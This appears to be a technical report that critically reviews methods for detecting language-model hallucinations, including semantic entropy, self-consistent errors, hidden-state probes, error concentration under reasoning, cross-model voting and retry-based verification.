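| Answers when the question is repeated | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Above zero |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation | High |
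| The same wrong answer in every phrasing | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Zero |
| The same wrong answer in one phrasing, the right answer in another | Depends on whether phrasing is an irrelevant detail | Semantic illusion | Zero for the first phrasing |

The sotorasib error is a confabulation to Farquhar and colleagues but a semantic illusion to Kim and colleagues. The last row of the table also shows that resampling a fixed prompt can't reveal whether an answer depends on the prompt's wording. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method by rephrasing the prompt.

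Kim and colleagues argue that current tests mostly miss confabulations, as they define them. They ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The methods included SelfCheckGPT, which is closely related to semantic entropy, but not semantic entropy itself. With ten rephrasings per question, 36% of the wrong answers were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% involved expressions of doubt.

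The detection results support their argument only in part. The seven methods that use some measure of uncertainty missed, on average, 34% of the confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions, so confabulations were not harder to detect. A difference appeared under an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know". Most of the former confabulations were then classed as expressed doubt, and only 4% of errors remained confabulations. The detectors missed an average of 50% of those, but miss rates varied so much between methods (a standard deviation of 34 percentage points) that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

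Kim and colleagues' category of confabulation also mixes errors that resampling can detect with errors it can't. It includes wrong answers that change each time the model is asked, which give high entropy, and wrong answers that are always the same, which give zero entropy. That may be why the detectors did about equally well on the two types of error at first.

The claim that the model "knows" the answer behind a semantic illusion also calls for caution, because it requires only one correct answer in 150 attempts (ten rephrasings, each with three instructions and five sampling settings). A model guessing independently among ten candidates would almost certainly succeed at least once. For the typical semantic illusion, only 17% of 30 rephrasings gave a right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Still, the distinction between semantic illusions and confabulations has some predictive value,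 since the uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations.

Other work on resampling keeps the older meaning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulations as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated answers. This report uses "confabulation" in that sense below.

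### Scores in newer tests

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reran the method on Falcon-7B-Instruct, one of the original models, and got AUROCs of 0.83 on BioASQ, 0.79 on TriviaQA, 0.72 on Google questions, 0.70 on SVAMP and 0.67 on SQuAD. The average, 0.74, is below the range that Farquhar and colleagues reported for their models. The rerun doesn't refute the original figure, because details such as the model that judges entailment can change the result, but it shows how much the score depends on the dataset.

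The approach also works to some degree on models trained to reason at length. *Know What You Know* (2026) drew eight samples for each of 1,000 problems from two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The entropy of the final answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Entropy computed over the reasoning traces did slightly worse, at 0.75 and 0.70. Neither measure is quite the same as the semantic entropy of Farquhar and colleagues.

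*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reports the worst result, from a test of four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of three subject areas. Semantic entropy was higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer worked best, with an AUROC of 0.69, followed by a measure of agreement between samples at 0.64. Pooling the subject areas may explain part of this reversal in semantic entropy. Error rates differed between areas by a factor of 37, so if answers varied most in an area with few errors, high entropy would be associated with correct answers overall, whatever the pattern within each area. With 600 responses and only five samples for each question, the study is too small to show that semantic entropy fails on small models in general.

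Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested hallucination detectors on four Llama and Mistral models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the languages with less training text, but the drop in the detectors' accuracy was often several times smaller. A detector trained on the models' internal states did better than semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, the reverse of what Farquhar and colleagues found for embedding regression.

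Training data may explain the reversal. Datta and colleagues trained on about 2,000 questions for each type of fact, and the test questions had the same form, such as "What is the capital of X?". Farquhar and colleagues had 400 questions, which were more varied. The trained detector also did poorly in languages missing from its training data, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. Datta and colleagues also used a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares word sequences, not the version that performed best in the original work.

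In the broadest comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 methods that use only a model's visible output. They used four dataset settings and four models, including the newer GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. No method was best across all models and datasets, but methods that compare candidate answers generally did well, as did combinations of several signals. Semantic entropy is therefore a reasonable baseline, but the advantage it had over the alternatives of 2024 doesn't extend to newer methods.

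### Varied answers that are all true

A confabulation is by definition both wrong and arbitrary, but semantic entropy measures only how much the answers vary, so it raises false alarms on questions with several true answers. Suppose someone asks a model to name a moon of Jupiter, and ten samples give Io four times, Europa three times and Ganymede three times. Every answer is correct, but the entropy is 1.09 nats, higher than in the bridge example.

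Ambiguous questions cause the same problem. "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" could refer to men's cricket (England), women's football (the United States) or men's rugby (South Africa). A model that knows all three results may give a different one each time. If it always assumes cricket, its entropy is zero, but it may still not answer the question the user meant.

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even with full knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues state that their analysis does not separate the two. Standard test sets rarely expose the problem because they tend to use questions with one accepted answer. Kim and colleagues, for instance, removed questions whose answers were date ranges or had the form "either X or Y". The published AUROCs are therefore weak evidence of how often the method would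 raise a false alarm in ordinary conversation, where people ask for suggestions, examples and opinions.

### When the grouping goes wrong

Grouping answers by meaning handles differences in wording well. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked which construction sector includes refineries and power plants. It gave several differently worded answers that all named the industrial sector. Naive entropy was high, but semantic entropy was low because all the answers fell into one group.

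Semantic entropy has more trouble with answers that differ in their level of detail. When a model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The method groups answers together only if each entails the other. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the answers went into separate groups and semantic entropy marked a correct answer as a confabulation.

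A looser rule fixes this case but can make the entropy depend on the order of the samples. For short answers about biographies, Farquhar and colleagues treated two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. "1998" then matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", although those two dates contradict each other. If an algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of a group and "1998" comes first, all three answers join one group and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 March 1998" starts a second group and the entropy is 0.64.

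Some later methods replace the entailment test with a numerical measure of similarity. Datta and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75, a threshold they chose with the help of native speakers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* also groups answers without an entailment model. This saves computation, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to be grouped together. No single threshold can be right for both a question that needs only the year and one that needs the exact day.

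### Long answers that mix true and false claims

Semantic entropy computed on whole answers is uninformative for long texts. Two biographies of the same person almost never entail each other, since each includes details that the other omits. Ten biographies would usually form ten groups and have the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats, whether they contained one false claim or twenty.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) had already dealt with this by checking one sentence at a time. The method generates a text, samples several more from the same prompt, and scores each sentence of the first text by how well the others support it. A sentence that the others contradict is probably false. The test set was 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. The best version asks a language model to make the comparisons and takes a lot of compute.

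A sentence can mix true and false claims, such as a correct birthplace and a wrong birth year. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) therefore checks individual facts, written as triples like (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw).

Farquhar and colleagues also split a text into single claims, but then have a language model write six questions that each claim could answer. The original model answers each question three times. The method computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the six questions. They tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True). Badly aimed questions were the largest source of error.

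Including the original claim in the calculation makes the entropy reflect disagreement with that claim. If the three new answers agree with one another but not with the claim, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4 and the entropy is 0.56. Without the claim, it would be 0. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a measure with this weakness. It draws 25 new texts, sorts them by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over those three groups. If all 25 texts contradict the claim, the entropy is 0, the same as if all of them had entailed it.

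### The cost of sampling, and probes that avoid it

Semantic entropy usually takes five to ten samples, so it multiplies the compute needed to answer a question by about as much. Grouping the answers by meaning adds more, since ten answers that all differ need 45 comparisons, each in two directions. Long texts take far more compute because each claim needs six questions, answered three times each. That makes 18 extra answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography in Farquhar and colleagues' test.

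Using fewer samples takes less compute but hides more of the variation. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9, ten samples will all agree 35% of the time, and five samples 59% of the time. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of the entropy to reduce the number of samples needed. The estimate combines the observed answers with prior assumptions about how answers are distributed. This method needed 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

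Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden state. For each training question, they saved the hidden state from one ordinary answer, drew ten more samples, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. Once trained, the probe needs only the hidden state from a single answer, with no extra samples. Training doesn't require the correct answers to the questions, because the labels come from the samples.

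On new types of questions, these probes predicted errors better than probes trained directly on whether answers were right, but less well than full sampling. *SEReDeEP* (2025), citing earlier work, puts the loss at about 10% of precision. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes newer probes that check long texts, also with less compute than repeated sampling.

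The probes worked even on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had generated any of its answer. Some of the variation is therefore predictable from how the model processes the question, and semantic entropy partly measures whether this model tends to answer the question inconsistently. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy also has the same main limitation. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give a low score to any false answer that the model would repeat in every sample.

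## Wrong answers that a model repeats every time

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats in all or nearly all of its samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) test for these errors by taking a model's greedy answer to a question and drawing 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They classify a wrong greedy answer as self-consistent if all 15 samples have the same meaning as it, and as inconsistent if any sample differs in meaning.

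A detector that only compares a model's answers with one another can't catch a self-consistent error. It gives fifteen identical wrong answers the same score as fifteen identical right ones, and more samples wouldn't help. It needs other information, such as the model's hidden states, a second model or a reference book.

Fifteen matching samples don't prove that the model would give the same answer every time. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 appears in all fifteen samples 46% of the time. The low temperature also makes samples more alike, so some of these errors would vary at a temperature of 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy.

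### How detectors perform on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. For each model and dataset, they built two test sets, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors were all inconsistent. The two sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of correct ones.

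For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.8820 on inconsistent errors and 0.4608 on self-consistent ones. The averages over all eight combinations of model and dataset are similar:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True), the model's rating of its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
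| Probe on hidden states, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe on hidden states, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy does poorly at detecting self-consistent errors mostly because of how the test is set up. A self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, the most confident score possible. AUROC compares each correct answer with each error, so a correct answer with an entropy of 0 ties and counts as half, while one with any higher entropy counts as zero. If 92% of the correct answers have an entropy of 0, the AUROC is 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46. Two of the eight measured values are slightly above 0.5, the maximum under this calculation, probably because the entropy was computed from a separate draw of ten samples.

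The other rows are more informative because they test detectors that use token probabilities or hidden states, which weren't used to select the errors. These detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, but the probes stayed well above chance, so the hidden states contain some evidence of error that the samples don't.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The share of errors that resampling can't detect therefore rises with size. For example, if a small model makes 100 errors and a large one makes 50, and each makes 20 self-consistent errors, that share rises from 20% to 40%. None of the nine models was trained to reason at length, so the trend may not hold for reasoning models.

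The size of this share in practice is less clear. In the test by Arana and colleagues, about two-fifths of all errors were unanimous, but over only five samples. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' answers, notes that earlier work had not measured the share of all errors that a consistency threshold would accept as reliable.

### Adding a second model's hidden states

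Tan and colleagues' remedy is to have a second model process the answer. One probe uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer and produces an error score s₁. Another uses the hidden states of the second model, after it has processed the same question and answer, and produces s₂. The final score is

(1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose on separate validation questions. The second model generates no text, so the extra cost is a single pass through it.

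On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The gains on inconsistent errors were about 0.03.

Much of the gain can come from using a bigger model. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.879, but the best λ was 0.85, and the probe on the larger model alone scored 0.874. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, so the original model's hidden states added nothing. A developer who can run a model of that size might do better to have it answer the question instead. But a different model can also help without being better, since adding Llama-3.2-3B, which is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, raised the score to 0.845.

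### The collision index

Many wrong answers are concentrated without being identical. Althoubi's collision index measures the degree of concentration. If a question has n wrong samples, and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Two samples are right, and the six wrong ones are 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 40. Then

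C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5) = 8/30 ≈ 0.27,

so two wrong samples picked at random match 27% of the time. C would be 1 if all six were the same and 0 if all six were different. The index ignores the correct samples, and it is undefined with fewer than two wrong ones.

The earlier calculations of how often a matching pair is right all follow one formula in p and C:

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²C).

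At p = 0.5, this is 100% when C is 0 and 50% when C is 1. In the discussion of voting, C was 0.5 on Question A and 1 on Question B.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike by comparing open Qwen3 models with themselves, using a setting that turns the reasoning trace on or off without changing the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show this, because the two usually differ in training data, size and much else. Bahuguna had tried the same comparison with a hosted model, but the provider accepted the setting and ignored it.

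Althoubi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, two Olmo-3 models trained to reason, and two Gemma-3 models that were not. Each Qwen3 mode counted as a separate model, making eight in total. The 1,171 problems came from MATH-500, AIME, AMC (an easier American mathematics contest), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options. Each model answered every problem eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples. Qwen3-8B still wrote out some working with reasoning off, averaging 1,674 tokens per problem, compared with 7,066 with reasoning on.

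C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off → on | Qwen3-32B, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

If the setting made no difference, ten independent comparisons would all go this way with a probability of about 0.001. These ten are not independent, because they come from two related models on the same problems. Althoubi relies more on the consistent direction than on the p-value. Only six of the ten differences have a confidence interval that excludes zero.

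A more serious objection is that the two modes get different problems wrong. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems with reasoning off but on only 25 with reasoning on. If the problems that remain are the ones with a tempting wrong answer, C would rise even if reasoning had no effect on how errors are distributed. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on only the problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. C was higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons, with a median difference of 0.124. He left out a tenth, AMC with the 32B model, because it had only seven such problems. The matched comparison is the best evidence in the study, although some of the problem sets are small (12 problems for AMC) and only four of the nine intervals exclude zero.

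Althoubi also reports that reasoning roughly halved the number of distinct answers to the mathematics problems, for example from 522 to 339 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. This is much weaker evidence, because the count would have fallen anyway as the model stopped making mistakes. With reasoning on, the model gave only about 170 wrong samples on that benchmark, so most of the 339 answers must have been correct.

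On multiple-choice questions, part of the agreement could come from a preference for certain answer positions, as Ding's shuffling test showed. Althoubi argues that this can't explain the rise in C, because the weights and the prompt were the same in both modes. But the reasoning trace comes between the prompt and the answer, and could make such a preference stronger or weaker. Shuffling the options in both modes would show whether position preference explains the rise. The mathematics results don't have this problem, because those questions have no answer options.

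The other models fit the pattern less closely. Before running the analysis, Althoubi predicted that C on MATH-500 would be above 0.45 for reasoning models and below 0.45 for the others, and the prediction held for all eight models. But on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, some Gemma values were higher than some Olmo values.

The study is a single-author preprint from September 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Althoubi released a record of every sample, but not the text, so others can recompute the results.

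### What concentrated errors cost a vote

On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy both in the four models with reasoning and in the four without. The average gain was 3.5 percentage points without reasoning and 1.1 with it, but the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time, so they had much less to gain. Concentrated errors should still make voting less useful, because a dominant wrong answer can beat the right one, but the smaller gain is not clear evidence of that effect.

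Reasoning also makes the model right more often, which leaves fewer problems where a dominant wrong answer could win. In the Qwen3 comparisons, the average share of problems with fewer than half of the samples right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. The reduction ranged from a factor of 1.4 on GPQA to 6.5 on AMC. Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel in total accuracy. They don't cancel exactly, since on the other four benchmarks the reasoning models recovered 16% of the missing accuracy and the non-reasoning models recovered 9%.

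On problems where only one to three of the eight samples were right, the vote was still right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others. Althoubi expected the lower rate for reasoning models, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), so the study doesn't establish that concentration itself harms the vote.

A dominant wrong answer wins a plain vote, and Althoubi found no significant improvement from giving more weight to confident samples. Seven weighting methods were each compared with a plain vote on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 tests. None of the tests showed a significant gain after a correction for their number. Without the correction, five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

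The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time, so these tests had little power to detect an improvement. But such frequent agreement is also a good reason not to bother with weighting. The average gain was 0.15 percentage points on MATH-500 and 0.61 on AIME.

A model's answer can be less likely to be right when the model is more confident in it. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals, including agreement and the probability of the answer's tokens. Among answers with similar agreement, a higher token probability meant that Qwen3-8B's answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but less likely with reasoning on. For the 32B model, it meant that the answer was less likely to be right in both modes, though only slightly with reasoning off.

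Bahuguna left open why agreement fails to identify the questions where voting hurts. Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning concentrates errors. As stated, this can't be right, because Bahuguna's two models had no reasoning training. The values of C with reasoning off are more relevant. They were already 0.65 and 0.61 on GPQA, whereas wrong answers spread evenly over three options would give 0.33.

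### Errors that follow from earlier errors

A model can also build on a false claim it made earlier in the same response. Kushal Chakrabarti studied this in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026), using long factual answers from Qwen3, Olmo-3 and Llama models with reasoning off. A Claude model with web search checked each claim.

False claims led to more false claims, and the effect was stronger in larger models. When Qwen3-8B mixed true and false claims in a response, 50% of the claims after a false one were also false, compared with 29% of those after a true one. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 80% and 74%.

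On one set of prompts, the largest Qwen3 model deteriorated faster than the smallest over the course of a response but was still much more accurate at the end. The false-claim rate started at 63% for the smallest model and 11% for the largest. It then rose by about 14% of its starting value for the smallest and 153% for the largest, which implies final rates of roughly 72% and 28%. These results support a narrower claim than Chakrabarti's summary that bigger language models are less reliable.

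In a further experiment, Chakrabarti used a larger model to adjust a smaller model's sampling. Where the two models diverged, the adjustment made tokens with unusual disagreement less likely while keeping the average disagreement the same. False claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% across six models. These reductions are an upper limit, because the method requires running the larger model alongside the smaller one and the figures use the best setting found for each model.

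Chakrabarti then tested whether semantic entropy detects the follow-on errors, using the measure from the discussion of long answers, which compares each claim with 25 new responses. In four Qwen3 models, average entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a series. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were also almost four times as many follow-on claims as first ones.

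The test measured entropy only on false claims, so it doesn't show how well the score separates them from true ones. It therefore doesn't show that the detector goes blind on these errors, as Chakrabarti describes it. Entropy can also be low because hardly any of the new responses mention the claim. If one response out of 25 supports it and the other 24 neither support nor contradict it, the entropy is about 0.17. A simple check for support would flag that claim.

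These follow-on errors are also not necessarily self-consistent errors. A false birthplace may lead to a false school in one response and never come up in another. Counting how often the same false claim returns in new responses would show whether follow-on errors are self-consistent.

### Why a model might repeat a mistake

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors come from misconceptions common in the training data or from biases introduced by supervised training, but they did not test either idea.

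*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tests real but misleading correlations in the training data as a related cause. For example, if most people with a certain surname in the data come from one country, a model may confidently assign that country to anyone with the name. The researchers trained models on synthetic data and varied the strength of such correlations. Stronger correlations produced confident false answers that detectors missed. Because the test was controlled, it shows that training data can cause such errors, but it doesn't show what share of the self-consistent errors in ordinary models has this cause.

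Reinforcement learning may also cause repeated wrong answers, because it rewards a correct answer whether or not the model has other ways of reaching one. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that reinforcement learning substantially reduced the variety of correct solutions at three model sizes. On a graph-colouring problem with six valid answers, the trained model became more accurate but mostly gave the same one. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that this loss of diversity transfers between problems, so rewarding correct answers on some problems could also reduce the variety of wrong answers on others. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes between never starting on a valid approach and starting on one but failing to carry it out.

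None of the three calculates C, so the effect on wrong answers is untested. Althoubi's experiment can't test it either, because both modes use the same trained weights. The obvious test would be to calculate C for one model before and after reinforcement learning, on problems that it gets wrong both times.

The third idea is that a model settles on an answer early and then doesn't reconsider. There is good evidence of early commitment. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of the answer after each reasoning step and found that it often jumps to a stable, high value well before the trace ends. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on accuracy. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a wrong first step usually leads to a wrong final answer, though a hard question could cause both. But in *The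 Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a model that answers questions about images had settled on its wrong answer by the midpoint of its reasoning in only 33.8% of its errors.

Early commitment explains why a trace doesn't recover from a mistake, but not why other traces make the same one. If each sample committed early to a different wrong answer, the result would be confabulation. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a case where the model commits early and repeats the same mistake. The question is whether to walk or drive, and the right answer is to drive. In 210 responses under ten conditions, the model chose walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear answer in the other six. Turning reasoning on helped by only about five percentage points. This is only one question, and the results don't show why the model favored walking.

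### How far other models help

Changing how a model generates its answers sometimes breaks the repetition. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied tasks that require planning a sequence of tool calls, focusing on cases where a wrong plan won the vote although a correct one was available. Resampling Qwen3.5-9B produced the same winning wrong plan in 24 of 25 tasks, and building the plans by tree search instead led to the same wrong plan in 14 of 15. With GPT-4o mini, sampling and tree search selected the same wrong plan in only 5 of 22 tasks.

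Estimates of how much a different model helps to catch repeated errors seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The two figures measure different things. The 87% covers only models that were wrong, on a multiple-choice test with few wrong options. The 9.6% covers every question where Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those that Llama got right, and the answers were free text. The 9.6% is more relevant to someone who wants a warning, since it is the share of these errors that the second model would repeat, giving no warning. But Llama had five times as many parameters as Qwen, and a model no better than Qwen might repeat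 more of its errors. Some warnings will also be false, because the second model disagrees when it alone is wrong.

Voting across models suffers more from shared errors. On the Colombian questions, a vote across 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing independently would be right on 98.7% of them. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

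*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) models this limit for a vote across models. Adding models helps if the wrong answers are spread out, but if the wrong answers are concentrated on one attractive option, the error can't fall below a certain floor. On MMLU-Pro, a calculation that assumed a single attractive wrong answer predicted a floor of 0.41, but the actual floor was 0.14. Allowing for six different wrong answers gave 0.155. Wrong answers on MMLU-Pro are split between several options, so the right answer is more likely to win the vote.

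Even models with no known connection can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. This was an extreme case, but more accurate models generally had more strongly correlated errors. If that continues, checking one model's answers against another's will become less useful as both models improve.

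*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the overlap by pairing every sample from one model with every sample from another, then dividing the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number with at least one wrong answer. Suppose each model answers five times, the first is wrong three times and the second twice, and all five wrong answers are identical. Then 6 of the 25 pairs match on the wrong answer and 19 contain at least one wrong answer, for a score of 0.32. The score is well below 1 even though the models make the same mistake, because it also reflects how often both are wrong at once, so it can't be compared directly with the 87% or with C.

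Some shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and found six that all four models tested got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to do so with high agreement across their own samples. The evidence that this happens more often than chance is weak, and one comparison used only 12 questions. Ding's possible reasons include flawed questions and shared misconceptions. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time is scored as having a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had people check 300 of their automatic grades and found one disagreement, but this only tests whether the grader applied the key correctly.

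## Retries and what their number reveals

A verifier, such as a set of software tests, can catch a mistake that a model makes every time, which comparing the model's answers with one another would miss. Retrying until an answer passes also gives a count of the attempts it took. An answer that passes on the tenth attempt often deserves less trust than one that passes on the first, although the nine failures don't make the answer itself any worse.

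### Coverage and the wait for a success

Suppose first that the verifier makes no mistakes and that the attempts are independent, each right with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one is right, called coverage or pass@k, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

E is the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success. The model always makes one attempt, and if that fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, it will need E more on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

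When each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02, the first success takes 50 attempts on average, yet 50 attempts give a coverage of only 0.64. A few very long runs raise the average, and about half of all runs succeed within 35 attempts.

Coverage, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is easy to confuse with reliability, the probability p^k that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.9 and k = 10, coverage is almost 1 but reliability is 0.35. Coverage is the relevant measure when a verifier can pick out a right answer, but reliability matters if someone acts on every answer unchecked.

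On a benchmark, coverage is an average over questions with different values of p, so it can't be calculated from the average p. Earlier work found that Pythia-160M, a very small open model, solved 0.27% of problems from the MATH benchmark in one attempt and 57% in 10,000. If every problem had p = 0.0027, the model would have solved practically all of them in 10,000 attempts, so p must be far lower than the average on many problems.

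### How much of the coverage is guessing

Some of the jump from 0.27% to 57% is luck rather than hidden ability. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich et al., 2024) compares repeated sampling with a baseline that doesn't use the question. The baseline lists the most common answers in the benchmark's training set, and its coverage at k is the share of test problems whose answer is among the first k on the list.

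On 128 MATH problems with k = 1,000, this list alone had a coverage of 73%, higher than that of every Pythia model, up to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3-70B, a much stronger model, reached 97% with 1,000 samples. Ten of its samples followed by 990 guesses from the list reached 91%.

For Llama, replacing the 990 guesses with real samples cut the share of unsolved problems from 9% to 3%, though the difference is only about eight problems. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model either knows the answer or can't do much better than informed guessing, which goes slightly too far for Llama.

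The baseline also has an advantage, because its guesses are all different while a model's samples repeat. Listing all 1,000 possible answers would solve every AIME problem. But guessing can't explain R1's coverage of 90% with 64 samples on that contest, because 64 different guesses would solve about 6% of the problems if the correct answers were spread evenly.

Yona and colleagues read ten responses in which Pythia-12B reached the correct final answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine of them. Grading against an answer key catches every wrong final answer but doesn't check the reasoning, so one success after hundreds of failures is weak evidence that a model can solve the problem.

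### When the verifier accepts some wrong answers

Most verifiers are less accurate than an answer key. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and also a share f of the wrong ones, which are then false positives. An attempt is right and accepted with probability p, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, so an accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With f = 0.05, the probability that an accepted answer is correct is 0.95 when p = 0.5, but only 0.29 when p = 0.02. The verifier is much less reliable on the harder question because wrong answers outnumber right ones 49 to 1.

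For a single question with independent attempts, the number of earlier rejections doesn't change the probability that an accepted answer is right, so an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first.

The count becomes informative when a user faces a mixture of questions and can't tell which are hard. Take equal numbers of the two kinds above. An attempt on the easier kind is rejected with probability 0.475, and on the harder kind with probability 0.931, so the easier questions drop out quickly:

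| Attempt | Hard questions among those still open | Chance that an answer accepted now is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 66% | 82% |
| 3 | 79% | 73% |
| 5 | 94% | 52% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 30% |

These rates are invented to show the mechanism. If the model retried every question until an answer passed, the number of attempts would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.79 across the whole mixture, but only 0.5 within either kind of question. The retry count predicts errors here only because it tracks difficulty, and the length of a reasoning trace can mislead in the same way.

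The number of retries can also fail completely as a signal of correctness. If the tests for a hard question pass half of all wrong answers, then with p = 0.02 the model needs only two attempts on average, about as many as on the easier questions above, and the accepted answer is right 4% of the time. A self-consistent error, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, is a more extreme case, because fixed tests either accept it at the first attempt or reject it every time.

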